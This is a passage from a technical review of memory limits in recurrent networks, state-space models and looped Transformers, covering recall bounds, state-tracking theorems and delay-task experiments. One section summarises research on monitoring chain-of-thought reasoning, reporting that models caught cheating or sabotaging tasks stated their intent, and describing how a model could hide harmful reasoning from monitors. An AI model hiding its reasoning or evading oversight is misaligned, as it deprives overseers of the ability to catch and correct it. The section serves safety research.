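Koren and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for any recurrent model. At a fixed precision per number, the state must grow at least in proportion to N_f log V. Hashing is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible method, but that factor is large. In the middle row of the table, 39 sixteen-bit numbers take up 624 bits, while a random value from a vocabulary of 8,192 carries 13 bits. By this measure, the circuit needs 48 times the counting minimum.

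The upper bound also covers most contexts, but not all. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, so it grows with N_f instead of √N_f, and the state needed for a guarantee grows roughly as the square of the number of facts. For 1,000 facts and 8,192 tokens, Koren and colleagues' sufficient condition for perfect recall requires more than 20 billion numbers. The uncompressed table would also give perfect recall with 67 million, so the worst-case guarantee is useless at that size.

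To test the theory, Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models of many sizes on 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024. They kept the best of several runs for each size, to measure what a model can represent rather than how often training finds it. When they replaced ND/N_f in the formula with ND/(aN_f + N), the accuracies of the simplified models fell close to a single curve. The constant a is 1 for a single query. It rises to about 5/4 for many queries because random filler between them creates accidental pairs. The full Mamba, with its gates and nonlinearities, followed the same curve only after they halved a to match the data, so the theory predicted the shape of its curve but not the position.

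The evidence for the mechanism itself is good. Projecting a trained simplified model's matrix back onto the vocabulary recovered the table of facts. A layer without the convolution failed completely. The trained models also improved on the hand-built circuit by keeping the codes for keys and values in orthogonal subspaces, so the accidental pair formed by one fact's value and the next fact's key added no noise. This halves the matrix size needed for a single query.

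Adding layers had a similar effect to increasing N. One layer with N = 12, two with N = 6 and four with N = 3 all recalled about 38% of the values. The results matched the theory less closely at larger scale. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell more steeply with vocabulary size than predicted, with slopes of 1.18 to 1.56 on a scale where the theory gives 1. Koren and colleagues say it is not yet established whether their laws apply to language modelling.

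### A sliding count

Copying and recall require a network to return things it has read. Often a network needs only a summary of what it has read, but even a short summary can require a large state. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) gives the example of counting the ones among the last n bits.

For n = 512, the count has 513 possible values, so 10 bits are enough to store it. But a state that holds only the count cannot update it correctly, because it no longer has the bit that leaves the window. With n = 4, the windows 1100 and 0011 (oldest bit first) both contain two ones. If the next bit is 0, they become 1000 and 0110, with counts of 1 and 2. A network that was in the same state for both windows would get one of these counts wrong. The same is true of any two different windows, because if zeros follow both, their counts will differ at some point. An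 exact counter therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^n windows, which takes n bits.

Approximation makes the task much cheaper. Feng and Meng study a source in which each bit is a noisy copy of the bit n steps earlier, so that the current count helps to forecast the next n bits. Always guessing n/2 gives a mean-square error of n/4. For a mean-square error E² well below that, the necessary memory is of the order of n/(1 + E²) + log n bits. Some figures for n = 512:

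| Task | Memory in bits |
|---|---|
| Write down one count | 10 |
| Keep the count exact | 512 |
| Keep the error just under 2.5 on every history | between 102 and 174 |
| Keep the root-mean-square error just under 2.5 | at most 47 |
| Always answer 256 (root-mean-square error 11.3) | 0 |

The 47-bit method cuts the stream into blocks of 99 bits. It stores the number of ones in each of the last six complete blocks and a running count for the current block. When the window covers only part of the oldest block, the method assumes that the ones in that block were evenly spread. It also reads the block boundaries from a clock, which Feng and Meng do not count toward the 47 bits. Storing the position within a block would take up to 7 more bits.

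The memory needed for the count depends on the source. If the stream repeated its first 512 bits forever, the count would never change. A network could count the first block and then stop updating. This takes only 513 states, which fit in the same 10 bits needed to store the count itself.

### Answering questions and generating a sequence

Feng and Meng find another gap in hidden Markov models, where an unseen state changes at random and affects what an observer sees. In their example, a machine has two hidden regimes. It stays in its current regime with probability 0.8 at each step, and it sounds an alarm with probability 0.1 in the first regime and 0.9 in the second. An observer who hears only the alarms can reduce the whole past to one number, called the belief, which is the probability that the machine is now in the second regime. The observer can answer any question about the future,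 such as the chance of an alarm within the next 50 steps, by averaging the answers for the two regimes, weighted by the belief.

A finite state has to round the belief at every step. The rounding errors stay bounded because the update is a contraction, the same property that makes stable networks forget. If each step adds an error of at most η and shrinks the old error by a factor κ < 1, the total never exceeds η/(1 − κ). Keeping the error in the log-probability of any future event to at most ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) bits, however far ahead the event lies. For ε = 0.1, Feng and Meng's observer needs 29 states, or 5 bits.

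Generating the future is harder because errors accumulate. A generator samples a symbol, feeds it back into its state and samples again, so it multiplies one approximate probability after another, and the errors in their logarithms add up. With K states it has at most K next-symbol distributions, and the mismatch adds error at every step. To keep the total error over T symbols below ε, it needs on the order of log(T/ε) bits. Feng and Meng's constructions for the alarm example use 9 bits for 100 symbols and 12 bits for 10,000. The gap has no upper limit as T grows, but it grows only logarithmically, and the sliding count is the more striking case.

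Private randomness removes the dependence on T. The generator draws a regime at random according to its belief, stores the result without outputting it, and then simulates the machine exactly. It uses the rounded belief only once and needs 31 states in total, which still fit in 5 bits. An ordinary recurrent language model has no private randomness, because the tokens it has read and written determine its state.

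The dependence also disappears if the error limit is set per token, as it is when researchers compare models by perplexity, because the total permitted error then grows with T. A model with a small error per token can therefore end up far from the correct distribution over a long continuation.

The lower bound on generation extends to a recurrent model trained to imitate a Transformer. Under an assumption about how varied the Transformer's next-token distributions are, the imitator needs roughly (d/2) log₂(T/ε) bits, where d measures how many independent directions those distributions vary in. Ignoring constants, with T/ε at a million, this bound would rule out a 16,384-bit state only if d were above about 1,600. Feng and Meng leave the value of d for real models as an empirical question.

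### The impossibility triangle

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proposes a theorem that no model can combine fixed computation per token, a fixed state size and the ability to recall a number of facts proportional to input length. Zhou compares this to the CAP theorem about distributed databases, which also involves three properties.

The proof starts from the fact that a state of q bits carries at most q bits of information about n random values. By Fano's inequality, naming one value correctly with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits. It follows that

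n ≤ q / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

With 16,384 bits of memory and a vocabulary of 8,192, a network can recall at most 1,531 pairs at 90% accuracy, about a fifth more than the limit of 1,260 for exact recall.

This derivation does not depend on the amount of computation. A model with a fixed state and unlimited computing time would face the same limit, so the conflict is between two properties, state size and recall. Zhou includes computation as a third, using the example of a model that keeps a fixed-size summary and rescans the whole input for each question. The example is meant to show that a fixed state and full recall are compatible if computation is unlimited. But the input must be stored somewhere until it is rescanned. Zhou's formal definition lets an answer depend only on the state and the question, and elsewhere the paper counts an external database as part of the state. By that rule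 the stored input is also part of the state, so the state is not fixed. Designers do have to choose between storing information and rereading it, but the theorem does not address that choice.

Two 2024 theorems, one by Jelassi and colleagues and one by Arora and colleagues, already rule out unlimited copying or recall from a fixed-size state, although Zhou writes that no formal statement or proof of the limitation had appeared before. Zhou's triangle adds an explicit formula for partial accuracy and a classification of 52 architectures that is useful as a catalogue.

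The experiments add little support for the bound. Zhou reports that the trained models used less than 0.1% of the theoretical limit and suggests that they needed their states for other things. However, the test sequences were so short that such low figures were almost inevitable. For GLA, a gated form of linear attention with a state of 65,536 bits, the formula allows about 18,700 pairs, but the 32-token sequences had room for only 10, of which GLA recalled 9. The comparison between architectures is more informative, since a Mamba model with the same number of state bits recalled only one pair.

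### Compressible text

All the bounds on copying and recall assume random tokens or values, but real text is far more predictable. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, a Transformer with 1.33 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 7.26 on the Pile, a large collection of text, or 2.86 bits per token. A random token from the same vocabulary of about 50,000 carries 15.6 bits. A state of 16,384 bits can therefore hold about 1,050 random tokens, but it could in principle hold about 5,700 tokens of average text if the network encoded the text using the Transformer's predictions.

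This second figure would be higher with a better predictor, which would need fewer bits per token. The true limit depends on the entropy of the text, which nobody knows exactly. It is also unclear whether training would produce a recurrent update that compresses text this well. Zhou acknowledges that models may exploit the structure of natural language to recall more than the worst-case bound implies, and lists bounds for structured text as an open problem.

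The recall bounds also assume that every stored pair is equally likely to be queried. A reader of a novel will probably need to remember the main character's name but not the number of a hotel room, and a network that had learned this could drop the room number and lose little. The alarm observer is an extreme case, because its 5 bits are enough to answer any question about the future, however long it has been listening.

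Some contents of a document, such as phone numbers, passwords and serial numbers, hardly compress, so the random-token bounds apply to them almost unchanged. A random ten-digit number carries 33.2 bits, so 493 such numbers would fill the 16,384-bit state even with a perfect code.

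## Theory: why more computing steps do not replace memory

The bounds on recall and copying apply to networks that read their input once. Whether computing for longer can make up for too small a state depends on three resources: how many steps the network takes, how many bits persist from one step to the next, and how much a single update can do.

Extra steps can replace memory on some tasks if the network can reread its input. Suppose a network has to check whether a list of 1,000 numbers contains a repeat. If it reads the list only once, it has to store which numbers it has seen. With rereading, it could instead compare every pair, which takes about 500,000 comparisons but little more memory than two 10-bit pointers.

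Extra computing steps stop helping once the network's state starts to repeat. A deterministic network with a b-bit state and a fixed input must return to an earlier state within 2^b steps, and it then cycles through the same states. For a 10-bit state, this happens within 1,024 steps. With thousands of bits, the limit is too large to matter, but the state still holds no more than b bits at any moment.

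### Unlimited and finite precision

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. The trick is to store the tape in the digits of the state numbers. For example, a number q between 0 and 1 can hold a stack of bits if the network adds a bit b with

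q ← q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

A top bit of 1 makes q at least 3/4, and a top bit of 0 puts it between 1/4 and 1/2, so the network can easily tell them apart. Multiplying q by 4 and subtracting 2b + 1 removes the top bit b. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, one for the tape on each side of the current position. The number of units stays fixed, but every stored bit needs two more binary digits of precision, so a tape of a million bits needs two million digits.

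Proofs that Transformers are Turing-complete similarly need either arbitrary precision or arbitrary depth, as Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. At fixed precision, a recurrent network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

Rounding can matter even on fairly short inputs. If a network counts tokens by adding 1 to a state number at each step, the count stops at 2,048 in the standard sixteen-bit floating-point format, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. To exclude such failures, theorists often assume "log precision", which gives each number a few times log n bits for an input of length n. That is enough to count to n or identify any position in the input, but far too little to store the input itself.

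### A loop with a small state

A looped Transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own hidden activations, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) compares two kinds of loop with a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The comparison counts only the bits that persist and can change between steps, so it leaves out the parameters, the input and any temporary workspace.

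The examples below assume activations of 64 sixteen-bit numbers, an input of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Design | What persists | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed loop | a fixed number of slots | 8 slots | 8,192 |
| Loop over the full sequence | one vector per input position | 4,096 positions | 4,194,304 |
| Chain of thought | the written tokens | 4,096 tokens | about 64,000 |

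Zhang proves that a compressed loop is a small-space machine, however long it runs. With s slots of d numbers at p bits each, an ordinary computer can simulate T iterations using working memory of the order of

s·d·p + log n + log T

The simulation works as follows:

1. The computer stores the current slots.
2. For each slot, it reads through the input three times: once to find the largest attention score, once to add up the exponentials, and once to accumulate the weighted average of the values. It recomputes each key and value from the input token and then discards it.
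3. It runs the result through the rest of the block and writes the new slot into a second copy of the state.
4. When all the slots are done, it replaces the old copy with the new one and adds 1 to a counter.

All this rereading costs time but no memory. A million iterations add only a 20-bit counter.

In the circuit value problem, the input is a list of logic gates, each taking its inputs from earlier gates, and the task is to find the output of the last one. The obvious method stores one bit per gate. A compressed loop could instead recompute a gate's value whenever it needs it, but it would have to store its place in the recomputation, and in a deep circuit that record can be about as long as the list.

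This problem is P-complete, which means that any problem in P (those a computer can solve in polynomial time) can be translated into it using very little memory. If a loop with a polylogarithmic state (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n) could solve it, polylogarithmic memory would be enough for all of P. Zhang assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that it is not enough, which implies that such a loop cannot solve the problem at every length, even with a polynomial number of iterations. A model with a chain of thought can, because it can write down each gate's value and read it later. Zhang relies on earlier proofs that Transformers can solve every problem in P if they may write polynomially many tokens.

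The theorem is about growth rates, so a designer can't use it to determine which actual loops are too small. With 4,096 tokens, for example, log₂ n is 12 and its fourth power is 20,736, which is larger than the input length. The theorem also doesn't cover loops over the full sequence, which can imitate a chain of thought by using blank positions added to the input as a scratchpad.

### The pointer-chasing and recall sweeps

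Zhang also trained small models to see whether performance depends on the size of the state. In the pointer-chasing task, each of 16 cells points to a cell. The model receives k starting cells and must follow four pointers from each. Its answer counts as correct only if all k endpoints are right. The table gives mean accuracy over ten training runs, with 16 iterations throughout.

| Chains | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Full-sequence loop |
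|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

With fewer slots than chains, the loop failed every time. A shortage of bits can't explain this, because eight endpoints take 32 bits and a single slot contains 64 numbers. Zhang therefore treats the slots as registers, each suited to holding one chain, and doesn't claim that the theorem predicts the threshold. Having enough slots did not guarantee that the model would learn to use them. With eight chains, eight slots scored only 0.04, and runs with 16 slots ranged from 0.11 to 0.99. The strict scoring exaggerates the failures somewhat. If errors on different chains were independent, a score of 0.04 on eight chains would mean getting each one right about two-thirds of the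 time.

The second sweep tested a gated form of linear attention on associative recall. Zhang varied the state dimension m, which is proportional to the state size, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Pairs | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 | m = 32 | m = 64 | m = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

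The median m needed for 90% accuracy was 8, 32 and 64 for the three loads, though individual runs differed by up to a factor of four. Softmax attention was almost perfect throughout. Linear attention without gates reached 0.98 accuracy on 8 pairs but no more than 0.11 on 16 or 24 at any state size, so a larger state did not make up for the wrong update rule or training.

Both sweeps support the claim that harder memory tasks need a larger state. Zhang held the number of steps fixed in both, so they don't test whether extra steps can compensate for a small state.

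### Tracking the order of five objects

Some models with large states fail at tasks that need very little memory. Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text describes a long series of swaps. There are 120 possible orders, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one. A classical recurrent network with one layer can track the order at any length by giving each order its own state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba cannot do this at every length with a fixed number of layers, provided that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

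TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. In NC¹ the gates have only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work had already placed log-precision Transformers in TC⁰. To do the same for state-space models, Merrill and colleagues write the state as a sum over past inputs:

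h_i = Σ_j (A_i A_{i−1} ⋯ A_{j+1}) B_j x_j

In S4 all the matrices A are the same, so each product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba they are diagonal, so each product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. TC⁰ circuits can compute both kinds of product at log precision. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the recurrence's result all at once, even though the recurrence looks sequential.

Tracking five objects is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. Multiplying diagonal matrices, by contrast, gives the same result in any order. With up to four objects, one can break the problem into a few stages in which order doesn't matter. With five, this breakdown is impossible, and the task becomes as hard as any problem in NC¹.

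Tracking variables in code or pieces on a chessboard can be equally hard. The chess result holds when moves are recorded only as starting and destination squares, but may not hold in standard notation, which names the piece.

Merrill and colleagues then trained models on three tasks that each have 60 possible states. A one-layer classical network handled every length they tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on the two tasks in which order matters. One of these tasks lies in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain that failure. Either these architectures cannot solve everything in TC⁰, or training does not reach the solution. A linear model with a full matrix that depends on the input also needed only one layer, which shows that a nonlinear update isn't necessary. However, full matrices take a lot of computation to train.

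### Negative eigenvalues and repeated delta updates

Parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd, is an even simpler task and takes only one bit of memory. A linear unit can compute it by leaving its state alone when it reads a 0 and applying h ← 1 − h when it reads a 1. On a run of ones, the state alternates between 1 and 0. This update multiplies the old state by −1, but the decay rates in Mamba and similar models must lie between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5 instead, the same run gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and in sixteen-bit arithmetic the state stops changing after about a dozen steps.

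Grazzi and colleagues prove that this problem affects more than diagonal models. At finite precision, a linear recurrent model with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its update matrices are real and nonnegative. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line.) Unlike the result on five objects, this one needs no unproved assumption. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, such as those of a rotation by 120 degrees.

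For the delta rule, the remedy is to double the range of β. The update multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, whose eigenvalue along the key k is 1 − β. If β can be as large as 2, this eigenvalue can reach −1, and the update becomes a reflection. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix is

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which swaps two entries of the state. Reflections also preserve the state's length, so the stored order doesn't fade, unless a decay rate below 1 shrinks it at the same time. The change adds no computation.

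Grazzi and colleagues trained models on parity with sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, allowing negative eigenvalues raised the best of three runs from 0.00 to 1.00 for Mamba and from 0.02 to 1.00 for DeltaNet, a model that uses the delta rule. On the five-object task, one layer of the modified DeltaNet learned the task fully when each token swapped two objects, but every model failed before length 30 when tokens were arbitrary permutations. Mamba did poorly on all versions of this task even with negative eigenvalues, as expected for a diagonal model.

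An arbitrary permutation of five objects takes up to four swaps, so a model could perform several delta updates per token. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DeltaProduct* with one-layer models trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations and evaluated on sequences of up to 512.

| Task | Updates per token in the general construction | Updates that worked |
|---|---|---|
| All orders of three objects | 2 | 2 |
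| All orders of four objects | 3 | 2 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 4 | 2 |
| All orders of five objects | 4 | 4 |

The two tasks that needed fewer updates than expected correspond to rotations of a solid in three dimensions, and any such rotation is a combination of two reflections. The trained network seems to have learned this solution for four objects. In one head, both values of β were close to 2, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys.

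Adding layers worked less well than adding updates per token. DeltaNet with one update per token could not learn the four-object task even with five layers. It also did poorly on three objects with two layers, although Siems and colleagues prove that two layers are enough. Extra updates improved ordinary language modelling only modestly, and computation grows in proportion to the number of updates. In theory, several layers of products of such updates can recognize any language that a finite automaton can, but the number of layers in the known construction may grow exponentially with the number of states in the automaton.

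### The unproved assumptions

Zhang's separation assumes that P is not contained in polylogarithmic space, and the five-object result assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not these two. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and neither assumption is among the titles. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to his post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), and a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself establish either assumption.

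Complexity theorists know that P and polylogarithmic space are different classes. They don't know whether P contains a problem that can't be solved in polylogarithmic space, which is what Zhang needs. One of the October results shows that t steps of a simple kind of Turing machine can be simulated in about t^(2/5) memory. A long computation can therefore need far less memory than it has steps, but this bound is still much larger than a power of log t.

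If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, the impossibility proof for S4 and Mamba would fail, but the trained models' difficulties would remain. The parity theorem and the counting bounds on recall would still hold.

### Written reasoning as external memory

A Transformer can track the five balls by writing down their order after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The text stores the result and carries it from the top layer back to the bottom one, where the next round of computation begins.

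A recurrent model benefits less because the tokens it writes enter the same fixed-size state as everything else, so it can forget them unless it has some way to reread the text. If the whole list of swaps comes before the model starts writing, the model must also store that list. There are ten possible swaps of two balls among five, so storing 1,000 random swaps takes about 3,300 bits, while storing the order of the balls takes 7.

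Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the Transformer's dependence on text in an argument about AI safety. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never down to an earlier layer. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through written tokens. If each of 100 layers could perform one step, 10,000 dependent steps would have to pass through the text about 100 times. A person or another program could check that text for signs of planned misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues report that models caught cheating or sabotaging a task have often stated their intention in their reasoning.

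The architecture guarantees only that some of the information is in the tokens. People can read it because training on human text teaches models to use words in their usual sense. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change if developers train heavily on final results alone, or reward reasoning for looking acceptable. A model could also write harmless text while doing the harmful part of its reasoning within its layers. The argument is strongest for plans that need long serial reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require such reasoning.

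Larger hidden states weaken the argument further. A vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about a thousand times as much information as one written token. Korbak and colleagues point to experimental models that reason by passing such vectors from step to step and might not need to write anything. Zhang's theorem would limit these models only if their persistent state were small. The full-sequence loop in the example above holds as many bits as about 270,000 written tokens, but those bits can't be read as text.

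Ordinary models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that this progress in recent frontier models already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. It found that training specifically for monitorable reasoning can make the written reasoning more informative, but it does not settle how well the improvement survives further training.

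## Experiments with delay tasks

A delay task gives a network a few relevant inputs, then a long stretch of mostly irrelevant ones, and finally requires an answer that depends on the early inputs. These tasks are the most direct test of how far back a trained network's memory reaches. Most go back to the 1997 paper in which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM.

### Three tasks and the scores to beat

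In the adding task, every step supplies a random number between 0 and 1 together with a marker. The marker is 1 at two steps, one in each half of the sequence, and 0 everywhere else. At the end the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers, which is 1.2 in this example:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Marker | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

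A network without memory does best by always answering 1, the average sum. Its mean squared error is the variance of the sum, 1/12 + 1/12, or 0.167. A network that remembers only one of the two numbers can reduce this error to 0.083.

For the copying task, most later work follows the version that Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015) used in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*. The network reads ten random symbols from an alphabet of eight, then T − 1 blanks and a "go" signal, and must then output the ten symbols in order. Until the signal it has to output blanks. With two symbols and T = 4, the task looks like this:

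| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | go | – | – |
| Required output | – | – | – | – | – | – | 3 | 1 |

A network without memory does best by outputting the blanks correctly and guessing the ten symbols. Each guess adds ln 8, or about 2.08, to the cross-entropy loss, and averaging over all T + 20 steps gives 10 ln 8/(T + 20). This baseline is 0.173 at T = 100 but only 0.010 at T = 2,000. A loss of 0.01 can therefore mean that a network has retained none of the symbols, and losses on the copying task are comparable only at the same T.

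In the temporal-order task, two important symbols, each either A or B, appear in a stream of distractors. After "c d A e c f B d", the correct answer is AB. There are four possible answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time, and a network that remembers only one of the two symbols can get 50%. A harder version has three important symbols and eight possible answers.

### Early results

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM solved the adding task with sequences of up to 1,000 steps, as well as other long-gap tasks that earlier recurrent learning algorithms had failed to solve. Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, solved the adding task with sequences ten times as long without training any recurrent weights. A network of 100 slowly changing tanh units processed sequences of at least 10,000 steps, with both marked numbers in the first half. The target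 was half the sum of the marked numbers, and linear regression on 300 training sequences set the output weights. All 100 random networks succeeded, and no test error exceeded 0.0034.

However, the output weights in these networks had an average size of 1.6 billion. At that size, an error of one billionth in a single unit would shift the answer by more than 1. The old inputs left a usable trace after thousands of steps only because the simulation had almost no noise.

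Jaeger also found that one of the standard tasks was close to trivial. The network had to identify the first of 1,000 symbols, which was always one of two symbols that appeared nowhere else in the sequence. The best setting had no recurrent connections between units. Each unit added up its inputs and leaked a millionth of the total per step, and the first symbol remained identifiable in the sum. Jaeger noted that essentially any sequence length would have worked.

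Copying was much harder for these networks. With 5 random bits to remember, 500 units were enough for a gap of 1,000 steps. With ten symbols from an alphabet of five, or about 23 bits, Jaeger used 2,000 units for a gap of 300 steps. Jaeger did not try longer gaps because of the limits of a laptop. The 5-bit task has only 32 possible sequences, so Jaeger trained and tested on the same sequences.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained the recurrent weights too, and compared a unitary network with tanh networks and LSTMs of about 6,500 parameters each. On the copying task, the unitary network quickly reached a perfect score at every gap up to 500 steps, while the LSTM beat the memoryless baseline only at a gap of 100. The unitary network had no such advantage on the adding task, which used larger networks. Both it and the LSTM did well up to 400 steps and only partly learned the task at 750, while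 the tanh network never beat the baseline.

The LSTM failed at 750 steps even though its memory reached back far enough. Its answers had a correlation of 0.991 with the first of the two marked numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the state had saturated by the time the second number arrived, so the network could no longer store it.

### An integrator for adding and a rotation for copying

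Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016), in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, explain why the rankings differ by building a solution to each task by hand. Adding needs a state of just one number:

h_t = h_{t−1} + max(0, number + marker − 1)

When the marker is 0, the expression in brackets adds nothing, because the number is at most 1. When the marker is 1, the expression adds the number itself. In the example above, the state is 0 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 1.2 from the fifth onwards. A network like this is an integrator. It keeps its total for any length of time, and it works regardless of when the marked numbers arrive.

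Copying needs the order of the symbols, which a plain sum loses. If an integrator adds up a pattern for each symbol, "3 1" and "1 3" leave it in the same state. The hand-built solution uses rotation instead. It stores each symbol as a pattern of d pointers, like the hands of d clocks, and turns every pointer by its own fixed angle at each step. If there are S symbols, the angles are

2π l_j / (T + S)

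where l_j is a random whole number for pointer j. After T + S steps every pointer has made a whole number of turns. The first symbol's pattern is therefore back in its original position exactly when the network has to output it. The other symbols arrived later, so their pointers are still scattered and look like noise. One step later the second symbol lines up, then the third, and so on.

The noise from the other symbols has a mean square of about (S − 1)/d, compared with 1 for the symbol that has lined up. For 10 symbols and 128 pointers, this is 0.07. The gap T doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer delay makes almost no difference once a network has found this solution. Henaff and colleagues saw no strong dependence on T, but their construction failed more often with more symbols or a larger alphabet.

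To see whether training finds these solutions, Henaff and colleagues trained networks with a linear state update, starting some from the identity matrix (an integrator) and others from a random orthogonal matrix (a set of rotations). The networks with orthogonal initialization solved copying almost immediately, while those with identity initialization never did. On adding, the identity-initialized networks learned quickly, and the orthogonal ones took a very long time or failed. The LSTM solved adding easily and copying eventually. Arjovsky and colleagues had obtained a worse result with the LSTM, and Henaff and colleagues tentatively attribute the discrepancy to differences between LSTM versions.

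Because rotation changes a pointer's direction but not its length, Henaff and colleagues also gave the output layer the pointers' lengths. With orthogonal initialization, this network solved the copying task and approximately solved the adding task, although it learned adding more slowly than the integrator did.

Henaff and colleagues then moved the "go" signal to a random time. With T = 100, a much shorter gap than in the other trials, none of the linear networks beat the baseline, including the one with pointer lengths. The LSTM solved the task slowly. The rotating solution brings the symbols back after a fixed delay, so it doesn't work when the recall time isn't known in advance. A perfect score on standard copying at T = 500 therefore doesn't show that a network can hold ten symbols and recall them at an unpredictable time. Henaff and colleagues call the result a classic example of how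 a detail of a synthetic benchmark can favour one model.

### Longer delays with the same few bits

Later experiments used longer delays. *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs* (2016) reports better results than the LSTM and earlier unitary networks at a delay of T = 1,000, and *Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform* (2018) extends the copying task to T = 2,000.

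In October 2026, Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing*, proposed a network whose neurons communicate through a simulated medium that carries waves. In its simplest form the medium follows

ψ_t = Wψ_{t−1} − αψ_{t−2} + Bh_{t−1}

where ψ is the state of the medium and h the state of the neurons. At α = 1 the waves lose no energy, and below 1 they die away. In an ordinary tanh network, the slope of the tanh multiplies the whole recurrent signal, so large inputs speed up forgetting. Here the nonlinearity affects only the neurons' contribution to the medium. Under some conditions on the matrices, every mode of the error signal then changes by a factor of exactly √α at each step, whatever the input. The proof treats each step separately, and products over many steps could still grow or shrink.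 In one trained network, the measured sensitivity to an early state changed by only about 6% over 783 steps.

With 56 neurons, this network copied five tokens of 4 bits each with about 99% accuracy at total lengths of up to 1,024. Networks with direct access to up to 15 of their own past states all lost accuracy as the sequences grew longer. When the α values were learned during training, accuracy on 128-step sequences stayed at chance until one of them came close to 1. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 in part of the network for their main experiments.

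Their other tests show that a long memory horizon does not guarantee the best accuracy. In one, the network reads a small photograph in 32 steps, then noise up to step 1,000, and then names the object in the photograph. The amount of noise made almost no difference, but accuracy was only 57.8%, below the 60.5% of the best earlier network in their comparison. On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, the wave network reached 96.3%, well above the 91.4% of the 2015 unitary network but below the 98.3% that Gu and colleagues had reported for HiPPO in 2020.

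Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved copying and adding with a shift register that holds eight numbers for every step of the sequence, or 2,000 numbers for adding over 250 steps. An orthogonal network of the same size failed on adding at 100 and 250 steps and on copying at 250. Dobson and Ragni argue that preserving the strength of error signals is not enough, because the effects of different inputs can end up pointing in the same few directions of the state. Their concern is reasonable, but their evidence against orthogonal networks is weak because they tested one with a nonlinear update. Henaff and colleagues trained a linear orthogonal network that solved copying with 80 units. The shift register avoids the problem only by storing every input, so it has to grow with the sequence.

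Across these copying experiments, the gap varied much more than the amount of information:

| Network | Gap in steps | Random content in bits |
|---|---|---|
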